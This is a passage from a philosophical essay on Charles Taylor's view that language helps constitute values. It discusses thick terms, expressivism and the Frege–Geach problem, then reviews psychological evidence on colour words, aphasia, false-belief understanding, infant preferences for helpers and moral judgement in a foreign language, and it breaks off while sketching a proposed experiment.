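Žanić (2017), in *The Power of Language*, replies to Taylor in this spirit. He takes Taylor's human meanings to be simply the meanings of thick terms, and divides the meaning of "loyalty" into four layers: a description that covers the set of loyal acts, a partly evaluative description ("proneness to help those one is obliged to"), an instruction to be like that, and an expression of approval. He also thinks concepts do most of what Taylor credits to words. When young people began calling an attitude "cool", they already had a rough, emotionally coloured idea of it, and the word made the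 idea firmer. People can also create an institutional fact by putting a crown on someone's head.

Taylor could accept the example of the crown, since he counts ritual as expression. The analysis into layers has a more serious problem. If the first layer of "loyalty" is the set of loyal acts, then anyone who uses the analysis must already be able to tell which acts are loyal, and McDowell's outsider cannot. The problem is made worse by differences in what people mean by loyalty. As Žanić notes in summarising Taylor, a samurai and a member of a modern individualistic society have different notions of it.

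Football also suggests that being social is not enough to explain the difference. "Offside" and "unsporting" both apply only because people play football. A newcomer can learn "offside" from the rule book and apply it to moves nobody has tried before, without caring who wins or seeing why anyone wanted the rule. The rule book also gives examples of unsporting behaviour, which referees punish, but players keep thinking of new ways to be unsporting. The newcomer will miss many of them unless he has some idea of what people value in a fair contest.

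Even so, the difference may be one of degree. Other words also have a point that users must grasp, since a person has to know what chairs are for to see that a beanbag is a chair. But chairs are for resting the legs, and creatures without language need to do that too. "Cruel" is closer to "chair" than one might expect, because so much cruelty involves pain, which creatures without language also feel. Children also learn words like "kind" and "cruel" early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Rosalind Hursthouse's claim that even toddlers can know what it takes to follow the rule "Be kind to your brother". Few people would expect a toddler to know what it takes to be noble. The asymmetry therefore looks stronger for *kalon*, "noble" and "chaste" than for "kind" and "cruel". This means that "cruel", one of philosophers' favourite examples,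 is not among the best ones for Taylor.

### Good and bad

Taylor's claim fits thin terms, such as "good" and "right", least well. People can agree that an act was right but have quite different ideas of what made it right, which Elstein and Hurka treat as the mark of a thin term. So it is hard to see how "good" could give a feeling a definite shape, as "indignation" did for the man who came out of his meeting unsettled. Metaethical expressivists say people use "good" to express approval, but that is a different theory, and a person could presumably approve of something without having the word.

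How much this matters depends on whether thick or thin terms come first. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members hardly reflect on their way of life and use only thick terms. He thought they could know such a term applied to an act without having any word for "bad". In his view, people need thin terms when they step back from their practices and ask whether to continue them. If he is right, "good" develops from words like "noble" and depends indirectly on the ways of life that gave those words their purpose.

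Elstein and Hurka think the dependence runs the other way. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth preserving, and it would be strange to say it was worth preserving because they were courageous. If all thick terms depend on thin ones in this way, Taylor's asymmetry comes down to a claim about "good" and "bad", the words it suits least. They seem right about the order of explanation in this example. But they also allow that people may discover these things in a different order. A Greek boy might well have come to think his city was worth dying for by hearing people call its defenders brave.

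Taylor argues that even people who try to live by thin terms can't quite manage it. Utilitarians rank outcomes by how much happiness they contain and officially recognise no higher or lower desires. According to Meijer, Taylor replies that utilitarians also treat sympathy as something people ought to feel, and as part of a higher way of living, so they do practise strong evaluation. This may be true, but it does not show that they need thick terms, because "higher" is nearly as thin as "good".

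M's case is better evidence that some moral thinking needs thick terms. With only "good" and "bad", she could still have decided that D was a good daughter-in-law after all. But because she had called D noisy and juvenile, she could compare those words with her memories of D at the dinner table. If she had only thought of D as bad, it is hard to say what she would have looked for.

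## If words help to make values, are values only feelings or inventions?

Taylor holds that even if the Greeks' way of admiring things helped to make the *kalon*, they did not invent it, and the word did more than express their admiration. Metaethical expressivism is the view that moral words express attitudes and describe no moral facts. Despite its name, this view came from philosophers who doubted that any observation could show a moral judgement to be true, not from Herder.

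### Ayer's exclamation marks

The best-known early version is in Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer held that a sentence makes a statement about the world only if people could test it by experience, and he could think of no test for "Stealing money is wrong". On his account, someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole it. The rest expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" is like writing "Stealing money!!", with thick exclamation marks to show disapproval, and nothing in it is true or false.

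Ayer distinguished his view, that moral judgements express the speaker's feelings, from the view that they report them. A dinner guest talking about the weather can show by his tone that he is bored without saying so. Similarly, someone who calls tolerance a virtue shows approval without claiming to approve. Ayer accepted the consequence that if one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they do not contradict each other. He thought that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts, such as what someone intended or what an act will lead to. If they agree on all the facts and still differ because their upbringings gave them different values, he thought they could only resort to abuse.

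A year later Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, put more weight on the listener. He wanted to allow that people can disagree about what is good, which Hobbes's account makes difficult. If "good" means "desired by me", then when one person calls something good and another denies it, he is saying that he desires it and she is saying that she doesn't, and both may be right. Stevenson argued that moral judgements mainly "create an influence", and said that his theory differed from the older ones as irrigating a desert differs from describing it. A munitions maker who calls war a good thing is trying to get other people to approve of it, and he might insist all the more if he found that few of them did.

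### Getting your brother to lie

Here is a short argument. Lying is wrong. If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid, but Ayer's theory makes it hard to see why. On his theory, someone who says "Lying is wrong" is venting disapproval of lying. But a person can accept the "if" sentence while seeing nothing wrong with lying, so she isn't venting disapproval when she says it. If the words get their meaning from the venting, they must mean something else after "if". The argument would then change the meaning of its words partway through, like the argument that an angler is sitting by a bank, and if he is by a bank he can cash a cheque, so he can cash a cheque.

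Peter Geach and John Searle each raised this objection in the 1960s. It is called the Frege–Geach problem because Geach traced it to Frege's distinction between what a sentence means and the act of asserting it. Schroeder (2008) argues in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that it goes well beyond logic. People can hope that something is good or wonder whether it is good, just as they can hope that it is green or wonder whether it is green. Every construction that works with "green" works in the same way with "good", although the two words are supposed to have different kinds of meaning.

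R. M. Hare gave the reply that most later ones build on. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. It means the same in both because "not" changes a sentence's truth conditions in a regular way. Hare proposed that "not" and "if" could change what people do with moral sentences in a similarly regular way, but he still had to explain how.

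Simon Blackburn proposed that the second sentence of the argument, the one with "if", expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion then has the combination she disapproves of. But Mark van Roojen pointed out in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. On Blackburn's account, "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not disapprove of getting your brother to lie" would express the same attitude as the "if" sentence. Yet if we replace the second premise with that sentence, the conclusion no longer follows. A person who accepted the new premises and denied the conclusion would fall short of her own standards, like someone who thinks lying is wrong and lies anyway, but she would not contradict herself.

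Allan Gibbard therefore looked for attitudes that conflict in the way contradictory beliefs do. Plans are a promising case, because a plan to be in Leeds at noon conflicts with a plan to be in London at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that Gibbard first held that normative judgements express the acceptance of a system of norms, and later that they express something like a plan. Someone who judges a remark permissible rules out certain combinations of facts and norms, such as the remark being a lie and the correct norms forbidding all lies. Because these combinations include both facts and norms, Gibbard can also account for sentences that mix the two.

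The word "not" still causes trouble. Suppose Jon thinks that lying is not wrong. We can't describe his view by saying only that he doesn't disapprove of lying, because that is also true of people who have never thought about it. Nor does he disapprove of not lying, which would mean he thought people had a duty to lie. So most of these theorists give him a further attitude, which we might call tolerance, and say that it conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that they have to assume this conflict, whereas ordinary theories can explain why "Grass is green" conflicts with "Grass is not green". Both sentences express belief, and the contents of the two beliefs can't both be true.

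Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023) say in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem* that no reply that treats moral judgements purely as attitudes has come close to general agreement. Hybrid theories add a belief to the attitude. On these theories, a woman who thinks lying is wrong disapproves of whatever has a certain feature, such as failing to produce the most happiness, and believes that lying has it. Beliefs can contradict one another, so they seem to supply the logical relations that attitudes alone lack. But hybrid theorists also allow that she could be right that lying fails to produce the most happiness and still be mistaken in thinking it wrong, because she may have picked the wrong feature. Bex-Priestley and Gamester object that a contradiction between two such beliefs therefore doesn't explain a contradiction between two moral judgements. They suggest starting instead with what it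 is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent.

The problem makes it unlikely that "wrong", though grammatically a predicate, only expresses disapproval. It does not prove that there are moral facts, since someone could hold that moral sentences are meant to describe such facts but always fail.

### The attitude and the word

In Ayer's version, the disapproval comes first and the word expresses it. A man who could only groan could feel the same horror at theft. This makes emotivism, as philosophers call Ayer's and Stevenson's view, an enframing theory, even though it denies that "wrong" is a label. Stevenson calls ethical terms "instruments" for adjusting people's interests. He thought words could change attitudes, but only by causing the change, as water causes plants to grow in a desert.

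On the expressive theory, the attitude may not be complete before someone voices it. The patient whose surgeon explained nothing before he operated feels uneasy for weeks, and then she says to her sister, "He should have asked me." Until then she could hardly have said whether she was frightened, disappointed with the result or annoyed by his manner. Now she resents him for not asking, and an apology for his manner would not satisfy her. Ayer would have to say that she had this resentment all along and has only now voiced it, which is possible but seems less natural.

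Later metaethical expressivists need not follow Ayer here. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from merely absorbing one, and tied acceptance to language and to the discussions in which people work out together what to do and feel. Acceptance in this sense could not exist without language, so his theory is not an enframing one in the way that Ayer's is.

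But the aim of the theory limits how far he can go. As Schroeder describes it, metaethical expressivism explains what a sentence means by saying what it is to think it. If we could identify disapproval of lying only as the thought that lying is wrong, the explanation would be circular. Gibbard avoids this by analysing "wrong" through blame, and blame through whether it makes sense for the person to feel guilty and for others to resent what he did. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, treats "admirable" similarly. To call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted, and only warrant needs the expressivist explanation. Both analyses take admiration, guilt and resentment as already understood. Much of what interests Taylor is how those feelings took the shape they have, and why a Greek's admiration for a brave death differed from a modern reader's.

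The two theories are therefore surprisingly compatible. Someone could hold that words help to form resentment and admiration, and also that moral judgements express these attitudes and describe no moral facts. If so, the constitutive claim is not enough to refute metaethical expressivism, and Taylor needs a separate argument that moral judgements can be true.

The Frege–Geach problem is less of a threat to Taylor than to Ayer. When the teacher who complained about the rich says to himself, "If this is envy, I should stop writing to the newspaper," he has not yet accepted that it is envy, and the word has its usual meaning. Taylor's claim is about what happens when the teacher accepts the description. "If I apologise, she will forgive me" is not an apology, but it is no harder to explain, because "apologise" works like "promise". Searle thought that "I don't promise to do it" means that the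 speaker isn't performing the act of promising, whereas "This isn't good" does not mean that the speaker isn't commending something. The problem is more serious for Taylor when he says that expression comes before representation in explaining meaning as a whole, because he then has to explain how words come to work so uniformly after "if" and "not".

### Brandom on making things explicit

Robert Brandom has such an account, since he begins with reasoning. In the introduction to *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom (1999) says that to express something is to make it explicit, turning what people could at first only do into something they can say. For example, a family always waits for others to get out of a lift before getting in. One day the youngest son pushes ahead, and his mother says, "We let people out first." They were already following the rule, but now that she has stated it, the boy can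 ask why, and she has to find a reason or admit that she doesn't have one.

For Brandom, the remark is a claim because it can serve as a reason for other claims and because someone can ask for a reason for it. A person understands "wrong" by knowing what would justify calling something wrong and what else doing so would commit her to. On this view, "wrong" keeps its meaning in the argument about the brother because its meaning is its role in such arguments.

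Brandom traces his approach back to Herder. In Brandom's description, Herder's model begins with an inner feeling expressed in an outward gesture. Brandom thinks this model is too simple for most of what people say, and he replaces "inner" and "outer" with "implicit" and "explicit". He also says it may be impossible to specify what was implicit without considering how someone could make it explicit. So Brandom, like Taylor, does not believe that thoughts are already complete in the mind before people put them into words.

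Smith traces the disagreement between Brandom and Taylor to the two sides of expression. Brandom stresses the doing, which can be proper or improper, while Taylor stresses bringing about something new. The mother's remark has both sides, since it says what the family already did and gives the boy a rule he can argue with. But Brandom's model fits the patient less well, because her unease lacked the fairly definite shape that the family's habit had before it was put into words.

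Taylor thinks Brandom also leaves out too much of what people do without making claims. In *Language not mysterious?*, Taylor (2018) argues that people can take part in language only if they also understand symbolic forms that make a feeling or a way of being accessible without asserting anything, such as the bikers' swagger. Brandom could answer that he chose to study what is special about concepts and left other kinds of meaning to others. This fairly defends his choice of topic, but it doesn't answer Taylor's point if claims depend on those other forms. A foreigner who had learned every inference people draw from "macho" but couldn't recognise the walk would not fully understand the word. This dependence is harder to see with a word like "receipt", which people seem able to understand without knowing any particular walk or tune.

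Brandom and Taylor also disagree about where standards come from. According to Smith, Brandom traces all of them to human practices, for which people must take responsibility. Taylor considers it an open question whether some have a non-human source.

### Courtesy or consent

Taylor disagrees with emotivism less than one might expect. Smith says Taylor would agree with emotivists that a moral judgement creates a relation between the speaker and the person she is speaking to. When a woman tells her brother-in-law that he was wrong to read her letters, she puts him in a position where he has to answer her. Taylor objects to treating her words as a technique for producing disapproval. She might have produced more disapproval by crying, but she wanted him to see that he had no right to read the letters.

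His more basic objection is to the assumption that the world contains only what the natural sciences describe in neutral terms, and that people project values onto it. One reason for the assumption is that scientists do very well without words like "shameful". But their methods set human concerns aside, so it is not surprising that their results don't include shame. This answer removes a reason for believing in projection, but it does not show that any judgement about what is shameful is true.

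Taylor argues that some articulations are better than others. If hospitals had expected surgeons to explain operations beforehand but had called this "good bedside manner" instead of "informed consent", patients would have heard many of the same explanations. But "good bedside manner" makes an explanation a kindness, which a busy surgeon could leave out without wronging anyone. It would not have captured what bothered the woman who said "He should have asked me". "Informed consent" seems to be the better articulation, and nobody could have made "good bedside manner" equally good by preferring it.

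People who adopted the new standard also tended to think that earlier surgeons had wronged their patients. If the words had created the obligation outright, that judgment would be a mistake, like blaming a footballer for breaking a rule that came in after he retired. Taylor thinks discovery and invention go together, so he can say that people invented a phrase and a practice of asking, and in doing so got something right about what surgeons owe to patients.

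Blackburn can say nearly all of this too. His programme, quasi-realism, aims to show that people are entitled to treat moral judgements as true or false without supposing that there are moral facts in any robust sense. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) reports that most contemporary philosophers who deny that moral judgements state facts follow this programme. For Blackburn, "It was wrong even when nobody minded" is itself a moral judgement, and it expresses disapproval of operating without consent, whatever people at the time thought. Taylor's criticism that emotivists make values a matter of opinion therefore works against Ayer but much less well against Blackburn.

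People can discover facts about things they have made. Chess players, for example, discovered that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. But nothing as definite as the rules of chess settles whether an explanation is a courtesy or a right.

Taylor thinks people can still reason about such questions. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, an essay in his 1995 collection *Philosophical Arguments*, he argues that a moral argument can show someone that moving from his present view to another would clear up a confusion or take account of something he had overlooked. It need not prove the new view from scratch. The surgeon may insist that only a patient's recovery matters, and then be furious when his solicitor settles a lawsuit for him without asking, even though the terms are excellent. He evidently cares about more than results, which gives him a reason to take the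 patient's complaint seriously.

This example would not have troubled Ayer, who accepted that people can argue about whether someone is applying his own principles consistently. He would ask about a surgeon who didn't mind what his solicitor did. Taylor can reply that hardly anyone is so consistent in not caring, and that a person's commitments are usually deeper than the principles he states. That is a good reason to keep arguing with real people, but it doesn't show that a consistently indifferent surgeon would be mistaken.

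### The gate and the duel

Taylor also criticises what he calls the mediational view, on which people know the world only through something that stands between them and it, such as ideas in the mind or sentences they accept. Demmerling (2018), in *Language, Concepts, and Emotions in Charles Taylor's The Language Animal*, asks how this criticism relates to Taylor's constitutive view of language. The two seem to conflict, because if language shapes what people feel and notice, then language itself seems to stand between them and the world. People would be checking their words against experiences that the same words had helped to form, and they might be unable to tell an accurate articulation from a familiar one.

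Taylor answers that people can check what they say against the things themselves. Suppose a man says that the garden gate is locked, and his wife pushes it and it swings open. She has found that he was wrong by dealing with the gate directly, much as a dog might, rather than by comparing his sentence with another sentence. In *Retrieving Realism* (2015), Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus base their defence of realism on this kind of practical contact with things. The defence is convincing for gates, and the constitutive view does not threaten it there, because nobody thinks that the word "locked" helped to make the gate stiff or loose.

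When people look behind their words about values, they usually find a feeling, a way of behaving or a relationship. The man who settled on "indignation" made a real check when he went back to his unease to see whether the word fitted. But suppose an army officer in the early nineteenth century refuses to fight a duel and is bitterly ashamed. If he sets aside the word "coward", his face still burns and his friends still don't call on him, but these facts don't establish whether refusing was shameful. His shame also depends on the code of honour he grew up with, so attending to it more closely may only lead him back to the code.

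The officer may, however, remember a regimental doctor who never fought anyone and stayed with the typhus patients when others left, and realise that he has always thought this man braver than the duellists. He could then conclude that he had confused courage with a readiness to be shot at over an insult. This is the kind of improvement Taylor has in mind. But the officer corrects one of his judgements using others, and he never does anything like pushing the gate. Blackburn could describe every step as an improvement in the officer's attitudes.

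Looking past a description to what it describes shows less about values than it does about objects. It shows that people can describe their concerns badly, and that a description is not right just because a speaker or a whole group accepts it. That is enough to reject the idea that values are invented as brand names are. It does not show that values would exist if nobody had ever cared about anything, and Taylor has little reason to claim that they would, since he thinks language helps to make human meanings.

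Taylor does want to leave room for something beyond human practices. On Smith's account, he thinks a work of art can disclose a moral reality that the artist did not simply invent, although it reaches other people only through a personal vision. Smith suggests the natural environment and other species as possible nonhuman sources of significance. A woman who has read a good poem about an ancient wood may call felling it a desecration, and mean that she is responding to the wood and not just to the poem. If she goes and stands among the trees, she may find that the poet got them right. But she cannot find out by standing there whether she owes the trees anything, whereas the man's wife could find out that the gate was open by pushing it.

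## What does the evidence show about thought and judgement with and without words?

Taylor's argument about shame relies on the claim that people could not have certain thoughts without language, which psychologists can partly test. Researchers have compared speakers of different languages, and have studied adults who lost language after a stroke, deaf people who grew up without it, and babies. Most of these studies test whether words affect thought at all. Taylor's argument requires more than that, because words could affect a feeling without being part of it.

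### Eleven colours

Colour is a convenient place to start because experimenters can measure it exactly. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that the basic colour words of all languages name categories from a single set of eleven. If so, colour words label divisions that people share whatever language they speak. But Kay and Regier acknowledge in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (2003) that the evidence was thin. Berlin and Kay tested speakers of twenty languages, seventeen of which were written languages of industrial societies. They did the tests near San Francisco, with only one speaker for most languages, and every speaker also knew English.

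Kay and Regier therefore used a survey of 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies, in which an average of 24 speakers per language had named 330 coloured chips. They averaged the positions of the chips each word covered, then measured the distance from that average to the nearest word's average in every other language. To see how close the words would lie by chance, they rotated each language's words around the colour circle by a random amount, and repeated this a thousand times. The real words clustered more tightly than any of the thousand random versions. The clusters also lay near English words such as "green" and "brown", although most of the languages have a single word for green and blue.

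Forster calls this line of research "a house built on sand" in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He thinks Berlin and Kay relied on misreadings of Homer's colour words. He also objects that words can share their best examples but cover different shades. The larger survey doesn't answer this objection, since Kay and Regier compared only average positions, and they accept that boundaries vary a good deal between languages. Their result does show that something other than the accidents of each language draws colour words towards the same places. This is less than Berlin and Kay first claimed, but it still counts against the view that languages divide up colours freely.

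Shared colour categories may not be inborn. When people look at a coloured patch and then pick out its match, their errors drift towards the centre of a category, such as blue. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, trained four macaques, whose colour vision is almost the same as ours, on a similar task. Over some 209,000 trials the monkeys' errors seemed to drift towards a peach colour and a teal, but a closer analysis traced this to unevenness in the colour scale. The monkeys shared no categories, though one had a category of its own. Garside and colleagues infer that shared colour categories require something like language. However, training may be enough without language, since Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, report that two monkeys acquired colour categories after nine years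 of working with the same coloured shapes.

### Russian blues

Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to call a light blue *goluboy* and a dark one *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this affects how fast people tell blues apart. They analysed results from 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers, who saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched it.

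When the blues were very similar, the Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds on average if the two lower squares had different Russian names, and 1,288 if they had the same name. English speakers showed no such advantage, although they placed the boundary between light and dark blue in almost the same place. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number during the task, but remained when they had to remember a pattern of shaded squares instead.

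Winawer and colleagues conclude that years of speaking Russian had not permanently altered their participants' vision, because rehearsing a number would not have undone such a change. The Russian speakers were apparently using the colour words as they looked. They may not have done so on purpose. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* points out that names may simply come to mind.

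The effect disappears when the word is unavailable, which fits the constitutive reading but doesn't establish it. The word could instead be a cause that has to keep acting for its effect to last, as a lamp needs a continuous supply of electricity to stay lit. Russian speakers lost only about an eighth of a second, and English speakers could see the difference between the blues without having two words for it.

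The finding may not be reliable. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, used the same task with more trials for each pair of colours. They compared 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen with 18 other students, then tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. Neither Russian group was faster when the colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary between light and dark blue. Martinovic and colleagues suspect that Winawer's Russian speakers, who were slower overall than his English speakers, had been especially slow with dark blues, which made their responses to the lighter pairs around the boundary look fast by comparison. In Aberdeen, the Russian speakers did divide light from dark blue somewhat more sharply than the other students did. But in Moscow the dividing line shifted when the experimenters showed more dark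 or more light samples, while the line between light blue and green did not.

This was not an exact replication. The Aberdeen monitor could reproduce only 15 of the original 20 blues, and the Russian speakers there had learned a second language in early childhood. Participants did not rehearse digits, so the most interesting part of the original result remains untested. In the main analysis, the Moscow group also showed no advantage at the boundary between light blue and green, where other researchers have found one. A further test of their response times did show this advantage, so the main analysis may not have been sensitive enough. Studies in other languages give the idea some support. *Language and Color Perception* describes research in which Korean speakers, but not English speakers, showed an effect at a boundary that only Korean marks with separate words. It is plausible that colour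 words sometimes influence quick judgements, but the Russian blues are no longer strong evidence for it.

### Reasoning after a stroke

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provides a harder test of the view that thought depends on language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review cases of people who lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believed. They also cite brain scans in which a network of areas in the left hemisphere responds when people understand or produce sentences, spoken or written, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's minds.

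*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with extensive damage to the language network. Neither could say the name of a single object in a set of pictures, and one could write only 2 names out of 60. The study concludes that people can understand events shown without words even when the network is not working. However, both patients did well at matching words to pictures, so they had not lost every connection between words and things.

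By contrast, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports poor reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language. Such failures are hard to interpret because a stroke large enough to destroy someone's language may also damage areas needed for reasoning. Successes are easier to interpret, because if even one adult who cannot form a sentence can do long division, then adults do not need sentences to do it.

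This counts against the view, held by some of Herder's successors, that thinking is talking to oneself. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, defends a related view against Fedorenko and colleagues, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. But he argues from linguistic theory and a comparison with art, and the patients remain a problem for his view. Herder's own early claim, that people can think only if they have a language, is harder to test with these patients, because they all had a language for decades.

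A retired judge who can no longer speak or follow a conversation after a stroke might still turn her face to the wall when a former colleague who took bribes comes to visit. She evidently would not need the word "disgrace" at that moment. But she spent her working life among people who used it, and they may have taught her to see bribery as a disgrace and not just as a way of getting money. Her reaction after the stroke is therefore poor evidence about whether she needed the word to learn to see bribery that way.

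Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the claim that language helps children develop certain abilities from the claim that adults still need it for them, and they call the evidence on development complex and controversial. Their list of abilities doesn't include feeling disgraced or resenting an unfair tax. So the evidence from aphasia refutes the thesis that all adult thought needs language, but it doesn't test Taylor's claims about human meanings. It would still affect how he should state those claims if people like the judge remain ashamed or indignant when they can't find or understand the words. The feeling would then include the thought but not the word, though people may have needed the word to acquire the thought.

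### Where will he look for his keys?

To find out what acquiring language makes possible, researchers need to study people who learned a language late or hardly at all. Much of this work uses a simple story in which a man puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, and his wife moves them to a shelf while he is away. Researchers then ask where the man will look for his keys when he comes back. To answer "in the drawer", a person has to understand that the man believes something false, and young children often point to the shelf.

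Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after the authorities brought them together in special schools. Its first users had few signs for "think" and "know". The psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed some of them for two years and found that adults who seldom used such signs did badly on a false-belief task that required very little language. Those who learned more of the signs during the study also got better at the task. This is close to the evidence Taylor needs, because these adults had spent years among other people and still seemed to lack the idea of a false belief, which most people acquire in early childhood.

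Other studies found similar results, with some qualifications. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* examined deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a shared sign language and communicated with gestures they had developed at home. They could take account of what another person could see, but failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. Some of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language also failed, despite having verbs for mental states, as did some hearing Spanish speakers who had never been to school. Having the verbs is therefore not enough. People may need to use them often, and schooling may also help.

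Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign are also useful to study, because they usually have no other difficulty that could explain a delay. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that these children are late to understand false beliefs, even on tasks with hardly any words. Their vocabulary predicts how well they do, and so does their grasp of sentences such as "He thinks that the keys are in the drawer", which can be true when the keys are somewhere else. Training studies give more direct evidence that talk makes a difference. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* reports that preschool children do better after hearing extra talk about what people think and know. The children had to give an answer in these tasks, so the talk may partly help them to show an understanding they already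 had.

For false belief, the access reading fits best. The man in the story believes that his keys are in the drawer whether or not anyone has a verb for believing, and learning the verb helps other people notice his belief. But the result also supports Taylor's premise that some thoughts depend on language, and some feelings seem to include thoughts about other people's beliefs. For example, a man who resents having a false reputation as a thief must understand that his neighbours believe something untrue about him. If he needed language to think that, he would also need it to feel this resentment, though without it he might still be miserable at the way they treated him.

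### The puppet on the hill

If babies care how people treat one another, some concerns come before words. In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of six and ten months a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the babies then reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* recounts that the babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests that they both liked helping and disliked hindering.

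The same paper suggests that the babies may just have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing, since the climber bounced happily at the top of the hill after the helper's push. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against the idea that babies were responding to help, and found that the preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. This fits the second explanation, since a character can be helped only if it is trying to do something.

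But other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to repeat a later study in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another to open a box. Neither attempt reproduced the result. ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same experiment, also failed to find the preference in a large-scale repeat of the hill study.

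*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists several of these failures and then reports a success. Its experimenters used a scene with a ball and recorded where the babies looked. They suggest that looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives each baby only one choice, and that the ball scene may produce a bigger effect than the hill or the box. They could be right, but we would also expect explanations like these if the effect were very small or absent, and the large replication should count for more than any single success.

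Taylor's view doesn't depend heavily on whether babies prefer helpers. He could accept that they do, much as he accepts that people act out what they admire before they have words for it. A baby can reach for a helpful puppet without thinking that helping is noble or that the hinderer ought to be ashamed. The failed replications don't support him either, because a baby may care about kindness without showing it by grabbing a toy. A reliable finding that babies prefer helpers would have mattered most for words like "kind" and "cruel", where the case for a special dependence on language was already weak.

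### Five lives in a foreign language

In a well-known pair of moral dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version you can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would use the switch, but few would push the man.

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they consider such dilemmas in a foreign language. In the second study of *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, 152 native speakers of Chinese read the footbridge and switch dilemmas in either Chinese or English. In English, 22.2 per cent approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, compared with 9.7 per cent in Chinese.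 Approval of flipping a switch to divert the trolley towards one person was almost identical, at 56.7 per cent in English and 56.5 per cent in Chinese. The footbridge percentages work out at 20 people out of 90 and 6 out of 62, so the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard if one fewer person had approved of pushing in English.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that using a foreign language reliably affected judgements only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where one person directly harms another. Even there, according to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the effect was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. *Beyond Trolleyology* acknowledges that the effect may be unreliable, or that a foreign language may influence judgements in several ways at once. The title of Costa and colleagues' paper therefore overstates the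 evidence.

Costa and colleagues attribute their finding to emotion. People learn their first language at home, among family, and a foreign one often in a classroom, so the thought of pushing a man to his death may be less horrifying in the foreign language. This causal explanation does not require the two languages to have different moral ideas. If the difference lay in vocabulary, Chinese speakers who read a dilemma in English should move towards the judgements of English speakers, and English speakers who read it in Chinese should move the other way. If it lay in dulled emotion, both groups should become more willing to push. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the finding to regional languages. Their speakers often live in the same towns as their neighbours and share most of their moral ideas, so this result also fits a difference in feeling better than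 a difference in concepts.

Taylor might not accept such a sharp separation. In *The Language Animal*, as Forster reports, he argues that feelings are part of how people understand moral words. On that view, someone who reads "betrayal" in a foreign language and feels nothing has not fully understood it. But the dilemmas mostly use words like "push", "track" and "five", which students of English learn in their first year. Researchers could test this view better by asking people about a betrayal or a humiliation, in words whose full force takes longer to learn.

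### Who places the last piece?

None of these experiments was designed to test whether a word causes a concern or is part of the concern itself. A study that did so would need a concern that people don't yet have a word for. Suppose pairs of strangers assemble puzzles online for small payments, and now and then one player does nearly all the work and the other puts in the last piece. Most people would be mildly annoyed by this without being able to say quite why.

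The researchers teach one group an invented word, "snicking", for taking the final step of something that another person has almost finished and had a right to finish. A second group sees the same episodes and learns, without being given a word, to tell them apart from similar ones by pressing a left or right key. A third learns a word for something irrelevant, such as finishing a puzzle quickly. People in the second group could make up their own word. To hinder this, half of each group rehearse digits while they learn, as Winawer's participants did while comparing blues, and the other half remember a pattern of squares.

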